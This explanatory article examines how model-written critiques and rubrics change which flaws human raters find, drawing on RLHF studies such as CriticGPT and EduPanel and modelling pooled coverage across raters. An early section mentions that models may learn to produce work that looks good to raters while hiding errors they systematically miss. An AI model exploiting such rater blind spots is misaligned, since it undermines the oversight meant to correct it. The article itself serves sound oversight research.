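# How model-written critiques and rubrics change what human raters notice

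## What are model-written critiques and rubrics, and why give them to human raters?

A model-written critique points out flaws in a particular piece of work, such as an essay, a program or another AI model's answer. A model-written rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights, for judging such work. AI developers and researchers give both to human raters, hoping to help them judge the work better or faster. Much of this rating is used to train and test AI systems, but people who review scientific papers and software now get similar help.

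Human raters sometimes have to compare two long research reports on the same question. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, read pairs of reports and picked the one they preferred overall, considering usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the query. Suppose a rater is comparing two reports on whether a mid-sized city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. Working alone, she reads both, perhaps forty pages, and checks whatever seems worth checking. She knows something about public finance, so she goes through the cost table in report A and finds that the total counts the same subsidy twice. She doesn't think to ask how cold weather affects a battery's range, so she doesn't notice that report B contains nothing about winter.

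The rater now also has a model's critique of the two reports. It lists two problems, neither about winter. Report A's total counts a subsidy twice, and report B's range figures come from a manufacturer's brochure. She confirms both in a few minutes. She would have found the double-counted subsidy anyway, but she would have missed the brochure because she had no reason to look up the source.

A rubric instead gives her criteria for a good report: it gives a lifetime cost per bus, draws on cities that have already switched, and avoids relying on sellers' figures. The criteria don't describe either report, so she still has to check both herself. She knows what to look for, but winter is again not on the list.

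### From a comparison to a trained model

Her choice between the reports is one data point. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the four steps that usually follow. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the dominant way of using people's judgments to shape a language model.

1. People rank several outputs of a model by some standard, such as helpfulness or harmfulness.
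2. If more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developer combines the rankings. In the research-report job, at least three experts judged each pair and the majority decided.
3. The developer uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how raters would score an output, including outputs that no rater has seen.
4. The first model goes through further training, which makes answers with a high predicted score more likely.

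In the third step, the reward model gives each answer a score. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point about 73 percent, and a lead of two about 88. Training adjusts the scores to fit the predictions to the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only which answer the rater chose. If she overlooked the winter figures missing from report B, the reward model is trained on a choice that didn't penalize the omission.

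Direct preference optimization, as Coyne notes, skips the reward model and trains directly on the raters' comparisons, so whatever the raters missed also affects the resulting model.

Rubrics can be used in training without comparing answers with each other. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. Each criterion was tagged Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, with Pitfall used for common errors that an answer should avoid. In one version of the method, the tags had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and an answer's score was the total weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. With one criterion of each type, an answer that meets the Essential criterion and avoids the pitfall but fails the other two gets 1.9 out of 2.9, or about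 0.66. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives this kind of weighted sum as the basic form of a rubric reward. A flaw that no criterion covers can't lower such a score.

In that training setup, a model did the checking. But Gunjal and colleagues wanted every criterion to be self-contained, so that either a human or an automated judge could apply it. Human raters also use lists like these.

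### Why raters need help

Expert rating is slow and expensive. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from real work tasks, each comparison of finished work took people from the relevant occupations over an hour on average. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers make about 3,000 judgments of AI-written legal work across 30 tasks, and valued the lawyers' time at roughly $48,500.

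Some work is too long for anyone to check in full. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. An expert lawyer would take so long to verify one contract that even a single rating would be prohibitively expensive. Reviewing even one chat transcript thoroughly can require extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026).

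Raters may also lack the expertise to spot errors. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its mistakes became subtler and harder for the people comparing its answers to spot. OpenAI called this "a fundamental limitation of RLHF". More time doesn't solve the problem, because a rater without the relevant knowledge can miss an error however long they look at it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns more generally that human feedback may become unreliable once models begin to surpass the people meant to supervise them.

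Mistakes in human feedback matter because models are trained on it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) raises the concern that models will learn to produce work that looks good to people but contains errors they systematically fail to notice. Random mistakes by individual raters mostly average out over thousands of comparisons, but if all the raters miss the same kind of error, training can reward the model for making it.

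Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check by themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the relevant skills. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean spreading oversight across many outputs. Shah and colleagues aim for human feedback that is as good as it would be if the person understood every reason behind the AI's output and had unlimited time to reflect.

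Critiques are the most straightforward attempt to get closer to that. They rely on flaws being easier to verify than to find, a point Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) make about software bugs in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They also ran experiments in which people looked for flaws with access to a model's critiques. In the contract example, a second AI picks out a few suspect lines, and the lawyer only has to decide whether those lines are a problem, which she can do before lunch.

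The asymmetry is real, but it covers only the flaws that the second AI picked out. The lawyer needs to know whether the whole contract does what the client wanted, and a bad clause matters just as much if nobody flagged it. Defenders of the approach can answer that a critic as capable as the model it criticizes, trained hard to find faults, should point out nearly everything important. That may be true, but it leaves open how people behave when the critic falls short.

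It is hard to tell from outside how widely labs use these methods in everyday practice. In 2024 OpenAI was beginning to build critique-writing models into its raters' labeling process. Two years later, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Labs publish little about how they collect ratings, so some may use these protocols without documenting it.

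### What each kind of help settles in advance

A critique points the rater to possible flaws found by the critic, the model that wrote it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a short program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "safedir". The program checked whether the file's full path began with the folder's path. The critique pointed out that this was insecure, since a file in a similarly named folder would also pass, and suggested a safer check. The rater still has to decide whether the point is true and how much it matters. Saunders and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The one-sentence critique said the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

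Both flaws are in one place, which suits the format. OpenAI acknowledged that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, but its own work had concentrated on errors that can be pointed to. If the conclusion of a forty-page report gradually drifts from the evidence, the problem is hard to show line by line.

A rubric defines what counts as a flaw but leaves raters to find the flaws themselves. This makes scores easier to compare and audit. Yang and colleagues write that a rubric also limits raters to dimensions chosen beforehand, so they may miss qualities its author didn't anticipate, especially those that experienced judges recognize but struggle to put into words. Their point concerns rubrics in general, and lawyers wrote the ones in their study. When a model writes the rubric, the dimensions are the ones the model chose, and raters may miss qualities it left out.

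People often help write these lists too. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that work in PowerPoint, two models drafted the rubrics, then six experts revised them, swapped, and revised again, which took about 150 hours in total. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for generating and refining rubrics automatically, recommends that human experts always review and improve the result, and says this still saves an enormous amount of time over writing from scratch. A model's draft can therefore affect what people notice both when an expert edits the list and when a rater applies it.

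A suggested label is a model's proposed answer to the rater's question, shown to her before she answers. In the bus case, it would read "report B is better". In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators labeled quotes according to a codebook. They saw suggestions either as text, which they had to read and turn into answers themselves, or as answers already highlighted on the form. A label alone gives the rater no specific flaw to verify, so she can check it only by doing the whole comparison, which is the work it was meant to save her.

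Working tools combine these. The fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues built can show a rater search results, selected quotations, and the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence, in various combinations. A critique can also imply a verdict. If it lists five serious faults in report A and one minor fault in report B, the rater can easily tell which report the model would rate higher. Similarly, a rubric with the boxes already ticked is a set of suggested labels.

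### What can change in a rater's judgment

Comparing the same raters with and without help can show how it affects the number of flaws each one finds, which flaws they are, and how similar different raters' findings are. These don't always change together. In the bus example, the critique took the first rater from one flaw to two. A second rater, who grew up somewhere with hard winters, might have asked about the cold on his own. Given the critique, he may still ask, or he may check the subsidy and the brochure and feel that he has done his job. In that second case, both raters' lists look full, but neither includes the winter problem. Pooled coverage, the number of distinct real flaws that at least one rater in a group finds, is therefore a different quantity from any one rater's count.

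Agreement between raters matters because developers treat it as a sign of good ratings. Coyne lists it as one of the two main checks on whether ratings are valid. Yang and colleagues caution that high agreement doesn't guarantee that raters are tracking quality, since they may converge on surface features only loosely tied to it. Raters who see the same critique could also converge on what it says.

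A flaw is named if the model's critique or rubric mentions it, and unnamed otherwise. The bus critique names the subsidy and the brochure but not the missing winter figures. The distinction is less clear for rubrics. "Avoids relying on sellers' figures" plainly covers the brochure without mentioning it. It is debatable whether "gives a lifetime cost per bus" covers a subsidy that appears twice in the total, so anyone who counts flaws has to decide.

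Anchoring is the tendency for a first suggestion to shift a later judgment toward it. For example, a rater who would have given a report 5 out of 10 might give it a 7 after seeing a model's score of 8. This can happen even when the model's score is right, and matters of taste may have no right score.

Over-reliance means following a model's incorrect advice and doing worse than without it. For example, the critique might contain a false claim that report A uses outdated battery prices, leading a rater to mark the report down when they would otherwise not have objected to the prices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes both over-reliance and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice.

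Neither term quite fits the rater who misses the winter problem because her critique covered other things, since every line of the critique was true and she followed no bad advice. Research on automation calls her mistake an error of omission. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes these errors, in which people miss problems that the aid did not flag, from errors of commission, in which people act on incorrect advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both as effects of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, in settings such as aviation. An experiment that only gives people false advice would not detect her omission. To detect it, the experimenter has to know what there was to find, for instance by planting a flaw in the report and keeping it out of the critique.

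## Do raters find more flaws when they are shown a model's critique?

Raters who see a model's critique report more flaws than raters who work alone. Most of the evidence comes from two OpenAI papers, published in 2022 and 2024. Both teams planted flaws in the work, but neither kept those flaws out of the critiques, so the results don't distinguish raters who found a flaw themselves from those who confirmed one the model had pointed out.

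### Summaries with a hidden flaw

In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a rater got a text of up to about 3,800 tokens (a little under 3,000 words), a question about one aspect of it, and an answer of up to a paragraph. She had to list as many different flaws in the answer as she could. A model wrote some of the answers and people wrote others. The same people also wrote deliberately misleading answers, each with a flaw they tried to make hard to spot, and recorded what it was.

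Each answer went to one rater with critiques and one without. The critiques came from the same model that wrote the model-written answers. The assisted rater saw eight of them, minus any duplicates, in order of how helpful the model estimated they were. She could click on one to copy it into her list and then edit it, though raters edited only about 15 percent of the critiques they copied.

Raters who were shown a model's critiques listed about 50 percent more flaws. On the model's own answers, the share in which raters found a flaw rose from 54 percent without critiques to 78 percent with them, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the increase came from minor flaws, especially information missing from the summary, but raters also reported more flaws they considered major or critical.

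Raters evidently checked the model's critiques to some extent before accepting them. Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading answers to review the results. Raters had found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time without help and 45 percent of the time with it. The writers judged 73 percent of the flaws listed without help to be valid, and 71 percent of those listed with help. If raters had copied the critiques indiscriminately, that share would probably have fallen further, because people rated the model's critiques as clearly less helpful than human ones on average.

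The control for time is weaker. Saunders and colleagues set no time limit and told raters to take as long as they needed to cover all possible flaws at least 90 percent of the time. They then recorded how long each rater took. An earlier round of the experiment compared two amounts of help:

| Critiques shown | Average minutes | Flaws listed per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 |
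| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 |

Extra time doesn't explain the gain, but the average times don't show how raters used their minutes. Raters were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so a rater with eight critiques could have spent most of her six minutes checking them, while an unaided rater spent that time reading. Also, no group got a different aid that took as long to use, such as a general checklist.

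### How many of the extra flaws were the raters' own?

Raters with help copied most of the flaws they listed from the model's critiques, and wrote about half as many of their own as unaided raters did. For every 100 flaws that unaided raters found, raters with help listed about 150, of which they copied roughly 100 and wrote roughly 50 themselves.

That may be harmless. A rater has no reason to write out a flaw that she can copy with one click, and she may have found many of the copied flaws anyway. But she may also have stopped looking once her list seemed long enough, and the total number of flaws doesn't show which explanation is right.

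The planted flaws have the same problem. Let *c* be the share of cases in which the critiques name the planted flaw, *n* the share of named flaws that raters report, and *u* the share of unnamed flaws that they report. The overall detection rate is

*cn* + (1 − *c*)*u*.

Saunders and colleagues report that raters shown critiques found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time, but not how often the critiques named the flaw, how often raters reported it when it was named, or how often they found it when it wasn't. The overall rate is compatible with different combinations of these three. Suppose raters report 80 percent of the flaws that a critique names. If the critiques named the planted flaw in 30 percent of cases, raters would have to find 30 percent of the unnamed ones to reach 45 percent overall, which is slightly better than the 27 percent that unaided raters managed. If the critiques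 named it in half of all cases, raters would need to find only 10 percent of the unnamed ones.

Flaws that the model misses may also be harder for people to find, so even a rate of 10 percent wouldn't prove that the critiques had distracted anyone. The fair comparison is with unaided raters looking for the same flaws. Saunders and colleagues released the critiques they showed, the flaws that raters listed and the planted flaws, so someone could attempt this calculation from their data. But each answer had only one rater in each condition, so the data can't establish whether several raters with help would have found the same flaws.

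The paper counts a flaw as "novel" if it wasn't the planted one, so the model may well have named it. Raters with help listed 0.24 valid and novel flaws per answer, against 0.18 without help, a difference within the margin of error.

### Bugs in code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tried the approach on harder material in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. The raters came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent around fifty minutes on each answer, and could run the code.

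Raters planted some of the bugs by adding subtle errors to ChatGPT's code. They described each error as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that a critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The other bugs were natural ones, which ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had reported. The natural set is easier because it contains only bugs that someone had already noticed.

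CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the human reviewers did. Other raters, who didn't know who wrote each critique, also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of comparisons on natural bugs and more than 80 percent on planted ones. (OpenAI's announcement also cites 63 percent, but for CriticGPT against ordinary ChatGPT.) These preferences reflect style and general usefulness as well as accuracy, so they aren't detection rates.

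McAleese and colleagues found that the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Some also didn't know a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. A critic model can help with at least the first two problems, because fatigue doesn't limit how many comments it writes and it has been trained on the documentation of most libraries.

In the part of the study most directly relevant to human attention, raters worked with CriticGPT. They received a review form already filled in with its comments, which they could keep, edit or delete, and they could add their own. Raters commonly kept or deleted comments, but less often edited them or added new ones.

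Another group of raters then judged the finished reviews, including whether each one had missed any clear and severe problem. People working with CriticGPT wrote much more complete reviews than people working alone, but these joint reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those by unaided people. In direct comparisons on natural bugs, raters preferred the joint reviews to unaided human ones 60 percent of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to unaided human ones 63 percent of the time, which is about the same given the margins of error.

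The people, then, mostly deleted comments. If they had regularly found serious bugs that CriticGPT had missed, their joint reviews should have been more complete than CriticGPT's alone. This is the paper's closest evidence on whether raters find flaws that a critique doesn't name, and it is discouraging but indirect. The raters may have found some new bugs and deleted about as many true comments. The people who judged completeness could also have overlooked a bug that appeared in none of the reviews they saw, a difficulty that McAleese and colleagues mention. They did not report separately how often people with CriticGPT found bugs that it had missed.

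### Invented flaws, and what it costs to avoid them

A critic can also report a flaw that doesn't exist. In a sample from McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT reviewed a short encryption program and made two complaints, about the choice of library and a missing security check. According to the caption, at least one was invented. CriticGPT can also overstate a real point. In the "safedir" program, it correctly found the insecure folder check, but it also objected that the program opened files only for reading and warned of "unintended vulnerabilities".

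Invented flaws waste raters' time and could lead them to mark down good work. A more cautious critic would invent fewer flaws but also miss more real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one.

They built a way to adjust this balance. The system generated 28 candidate critiques of each program and picked the one with the highest value of

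*reward model's score* + *k* × *number of passages it commented on*.

Here the reward model scores critiques. A larger *k* favors longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. Across the settings tested, the average number of comments per critique ranged from two to five, and the standard version averaged four. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best ratings for training a model, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each one.

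The choice also determines how much the rater has to find unaided. A critic that flags fewer problems wastes less of her time but leaves more real flaws unnamed, and she can't tell whether a short list means the code is good or the critic left flaws out. The omissions also follow a pattern. McAleese and colleagues noticed that the version without this search step had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs it had trained on. Every rater who uses such a critic gets a list missing the same types of error.

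### Does finding more flaws lead to better choices?

Developers want raters to find flaws so that they give better scores or choose the better answer, and some evidence suggests that critiques help them do so. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they found such a problem in 6 percent of cases.

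CriticGPT clearly found real problems that one rater had missed. But the fourfold difference overstates how much it improved the second review, because the 24 percent applies only to answers in which CriticGPT had already reported a problem. The other figure comes from "flawless" answers that were not selected this way.

Two other tests measured which answer raters chose, and found almost no benefit from critiques. McAleese and colleagues gave raters pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, where one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. Raters had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked and couldn't run the code. Showing them critiques of both solutions didn't significantly change how often they chose correctly. The critic was an early version, and the researchers suspect that it couldn't spot the bugs. They had needed many attempts from the model to get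 any correct solutions, but generated only one critique per solution.

Saunders and colleagues had a similar experience when they tested critiques as an aid to comparing answers, before turning to lists of flaws. They measured accuracy against the combined judgment of five unaided people. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, but the gains from model-written critiques were small and within the noise. The team dropped the design because detecting an effect took too much labeling. The measure may have understated the benefit of the model's critiques, because if all five people missed a flaw, a rater who found it with help would be counted as wrong. Still, developers most often train reward models on comparisons, and the evidence that model-written critiques help with those is weaker than the 50 percent figure suggests.

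McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training, but they didn't test this by training a model on ratings made with critiques. They noted that the assumption might be wrong because a critic can remove some human biases and introduce others, and a new bias that is consistent across ratings could make training worse.

### Flaws that never reach the critique

A critic can fail to name a flaw because it has not detected it, or because it has detected some sign that an answer is bad without stating the reason. Saunders and colleagues tested for the second kind of failure by comparing two ways of choosing between a pair of answers from a model. One used the model's own estimate of the chance that each answer contained a flaw. The other used the model's written critiques, which people judged for validity and severity, and chose the answer with the milder critique.

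For summaries, choosing answers by the estimates gave better results than choosing by the critiques. The estimates evidently held information that the critiques didn't convey, and this gap stayed about the same as the models got larger. The critiques did better in two artificial tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering reading-comprehension questions, where a program that knew the right answers checked the critiques.

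The model may have lowered its estimate of an answer's quality without identifying a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might, for instance, recognize the writing style of a person whose answers tend to be poor. A critique would then have no flaw to point out. McAleese and colleagues found cases of the opposite, where critics caught flaws that other models missed. They trained separate models to tell whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54 percent of the time.

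*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides harder material for such tests. Its five datasets contain long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked where its reasoning went wrong. The frontier models tested varied in how well they could critique these solutions. A critique that correctly says a solution is flawed but names the wrong error could be worse for a rater than no critique, because it sends her looking in the wrong place.

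Recchia and colleagues also report how human experts did on some of the tasks, but they did not test people who were shown a critique. The datasets would suit such an experiment because the errors are known in advance. An experimenter could compare how often raters find the errors that a given critique leaves out.

More recent critics can find many flaws that people have missed. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026), GPT-5 read 50 research papers and made 196 suggestions. The researchers judged 136 of them to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had overlooked. This is a strong argument for using critics, though a rater would have had to reject the other 60 suggestions. On the study's benchmark of known inconsistencies, even the best models missed almost half, and a rater who checked only what such a critic flagged would miss those too.

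Research on the quality of critiques often leaves out the errors that critics miss. In the *Counsel* (2026) dataset, people judged critiques of AI agents working on coding and customer-service tasks. They could mark a critique as "spot on", as identifying the right place but with poor reasoning, or as something the critic should not have flagged. Because the dataset doesn't cover errors the critic failed to raise, it can be used to train a critic to be right more often when it flags something, but it doesn't directly show which errors the critic missed.

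### Experts with a newer AI judge

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, studied how people used a more recent system that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated twelve videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated alone, then saw the AI's score and reasoning for each criterion, recorded how far they agreed, and could change their own score.

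The AI sometimes flagged problems that the experts had missed. One video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All twelve experts, working alone, had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the mistake. Dong and colleagues count up to 16 cases in which the AI may have identified something the group had overlooked.

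They also planted 26 errors, in the AI's scores rather than in the videos. Each false score differed from the AI's real score by at least two points. The experts had been told to verify the AI's scores, but not that any had been altered. Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if an expert rated her agreement with the score at 2 or lower out of 5. By that measure, the experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the AI's correct scores. Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29 percent of two-point errors and 55 percent of four-point errors.

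*EduPanel* uses "false positive" for undeserved praise, a score that is too high, and "false negative" for undeserved criticism, a score that is too low. In bug-finding, a false positive is normally an invented bug, so *EduPanel*'s false negatives are the errors that resemble invented flaws in a critique. The experts caught 40 percent of these and 51 percent of the undeserved praise. The difference may well be due to chance, because there were only 17 errors of undeserved criticism and 9 of undeserved praise.

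When the AI gives undeserved praise, it misses something that is wrong, so this case is more like a flaw that a critique never mentions. Undeserved praise is still easier to catch, because the AI had scored that criterion and asked the expert whether she agreed, which told her where to look. The form had no place for problems outside the ten criteria, and Dong and colleagues did not measure whether experts noticed any.

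Where the AI's scores contained no planted errors, the experts' average error against the reference answers fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's views. But the person who set the reference answers had also consulted the AI's comments. With references based only on the experts' unaided ratings, the improvement was just 0.05 to 0.10 points. No group rated the videos a second time without the AI, so some of the gain could come from practice. When experts noticed an error, they often left their own scores unchanged. They revised only 21 percent of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error, slightly more than the 17 percent where it was correct.

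### Critics in daily use

Few other recent studies have given people critiques from current models and counted the flaws they found. An experiment with professional developers, described in a later section, comes closer to testing whether people find flaws that the critique doesn't name. Meanwhile, OpenAI has put a critic into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer for AI-written code, which OpenAI built because the volume of such code soon exceeds what people can check thoroughly. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the tool reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80 percent of developers' reactions are positive. She presented this as scalable oversight in practice, so whether any leading lab uses such methods in production depends partly on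 whether code review counts as one.

According to a summary in ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. OpenAI designed the reviewer to favor accuracy over completeness so that developers would keep trusting it, which is probably sensible for a tool they could otherwise learn to ignore. But reactions and code changes only measure how developers respond to comments, so neither reflects bugs that the reviewer doesn't mention. The reviewer and the code writer are also the same Codex model, so they are more likely to share some blind spots. In the talk, Trębacz named over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

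How much people add to the critic's list may also depend on what they know that the model doesn't. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyzes earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods succeed. It finds that the human judges probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Such knowledge also lets a rater notice flaws that are missing from the critique, provided she is still looking for them.

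## How can each rater find more flaws while the group finds fewer?

When three raters see the same critique, they add mostly the same flaws to their lists, so each list gets longer and the lists become more alike. If the raters also miss flaws that only one of them would have caught without the critique, the three lists together can contain fewer different flaws than before.

### Four ways to count

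Most experiments report flaws found per rater, which is the average number of real flaws a rater lists. Pooled coverage counts each flaw once, no matter how many raters list it.

The detection rate on unnamed flaws is the share of them that a rater finds anyway, set against the share that unaided raters find.

Overlap here means the number of flaws that both raters found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. It ranges from zero, when their lists have nothing in common, to 100 percent, when the lists are identical.

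People who look for flaws without help often find surprisingly few of the same ones. The best evidence comes from usability testing, where evaluators look for what makes software hard to use. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found that evaluators who examine the same interface with the same method detect markedly different problems, whether they are novices or experienced. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports that agreement between evaluators ranged from 5 to 65 percent. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, by Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, four people analyzed the same videotaped test sessions and found 93 problems between them. Only 20 percent of these were found by all four, and 46 percent were found by just one person. Much of a group's value comes from problems that only one person notices, and a shared critique could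 lead the group to miss them.

### An invented example

Suppose a report contains 20 flaws and three raters read it separately. Without help, each rater has a 0.4 chance of finding any given flaw, so each finds 8 on average. The group misses a flaw only if all three raters miss it. With *N* flaws, *r* raters and a detection chance of *p*, the expected pooled coverage is

*N*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*).

Here that is 20 × (1 − 0.6³), or 15.7 flaws.

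*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted this formula to eleven sets of usability tests and got a close match in most of them. The average detection chance was 0.31. In the four experiments in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990), individual evaluators found between 20 and 51 percent of the problems. A chance of 0.4 is therefore plausible, at least for finding usability problems.

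Now all three raters get a critique that names 10 of the 20 flaws. They check its points and accept each true one with a chance of 0.9. They pay less attention to everything else, and their chance of finding an unnamed flaw falls to 0.15. Each rater finds 9 named flaws and 1.5 unnamed ones, 10.5 in all. If the critique names *k* flaws, raters accept a named flaw with chance *a* and they find an unnamed one with chance *u*, pooled coverage becomes

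*k*(1 − (1 − *a*)^*r*) + (*N* − *k*)(1 − (1 − *u*)^*r*).

The group now finds nearly all of the 10 named flaws but only 3.9 of the unnamed ones, for a total of 13.8. The table also includes a better critic, which names 16 flaws.

| | No critique | 10 flaws named | 16 flaws named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found per rater | 8.0 | 10.5 | 15.0 |
| Pooled coverage, three raters | 15.7 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
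| Chance that a rater finds an unnamed flaw | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Overlap between two raters | 25% | 66% | 77% |

With the weaker critic, each rater finds almost a third more flaws, but the group as a whole finds about two fewer distinct flaws. Together, the three raters make 31.5 finds, up from 24, but 27 of those finds cover the same ten flaws.

The group also had little to gain on the flaws the critique named. Without the critique, the three raters would together have found 7.8 of those ten, so even a perfect critique could add only 2.2. A single rater would have found just 4, and the critique adds 5. An experiment that measures raters one at a time therefore shows the larger benefit but not the group's loss.

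Reviews of real code have shown a similar split. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had professional developers review small programs, either from scratch or starting from a review by ChatGPT. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported an average of 11.8 issues, against 7.7 for those who worked from scratch. But the 24 reviews that started from ChatGPT's commented on 371 different lines of code, while 24 unaided reviews of the same programs covered 484. Lines are only a rough measure of flaws, since one comment can cover many lines.

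### When does the group lose?

Whether the group finds fewer flaws depends on how much less likely each rater becomes to find the unnamed ones. With three raters and 10 named flaws, the group finds fewer than the 15.7 it finds unaided once each rater's chance of finding an unnamed flaw drops below about 0.245. If that chance fell from 0.4 to 0.3, the group would still find more flaws than before, but if it fell to 0.2, the group would find fewer.

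The break-even point rises with the number of raters:

| Raters | Pooled coverage, no critique | Pooled coverage, 10 flaws named | Break-even chance for unnamed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 10.5 | None |
| 2 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 15.7 | 13.8 | 0.245 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 15.6 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 18.0 | 0.36 |

A single rater finds more flaws with the critique than without it, even if she finds none beyond those it names, because the critique alone gives her 9. In larger groups, the unaided raters find most of the flaws between them, so the critique adds less and any distraction does more harm.

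The critique can still do harm when a developer pays for only one rating per answer. She may find more flaws in each answer, but across thousands of answers, the types of flaw that the critic tends to leave out would turn up less than half as often as before, which would affect any reward model trained on the ratings.

A better critic can more than make up for the distraction. In the example, if the critic names 13 of the 20 flaws, the group finds about as many as it would without a critique. If the critic names 16, the group finds 17.5, so this critic is the better choice for anyone who just wants the longest list of real flaws. But the group has only a 39 percent chance of finding any given flaw the critic doesn't name, compared with 78 percent without the critique. If the four unnamed flaws are the serious ones, the group may be better off without the critique, even though its list would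 be shorter.

Current AI reviewers fall on both sides of that line. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran eleven AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, which would correspond to 14 and 6 of the 20 flaws in the example. With only 6 flaws named, even the individual rater would find slightly fewer than when working alone, 7.5 instead of 8. Together, the systems caught 93 errors. The seven that none caught were all omissions, such as a missing statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. This suggests that the unnamed flaws may not be a random sample, but no human raters took part, so the study can't show whether people would have noticed what the systems missed.

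The effect on the group also depends on which flaws the critic names. Suppose the 20 flaws are not equally easy to see, and an unaided rater has a 0.6 chance of finding each of the ten easy ones and a 0.2 chance of finding each of the ten hard ones. She still finds 8 on average, and the group finds 14.2. If the critic names the ten easy flaws, the group finds fewer than it would without the critic once each rater's chance of finding a hard flaw drops from 0.2 to below about 0.17. If the critic names the ten hard flaws instead, the chance of finding an easy one would have to fall from 0.6 to below that same 0.17. For the same number of named flaws, a critic that repeats what people already see is therefore much riskier than one that finds what they miss.

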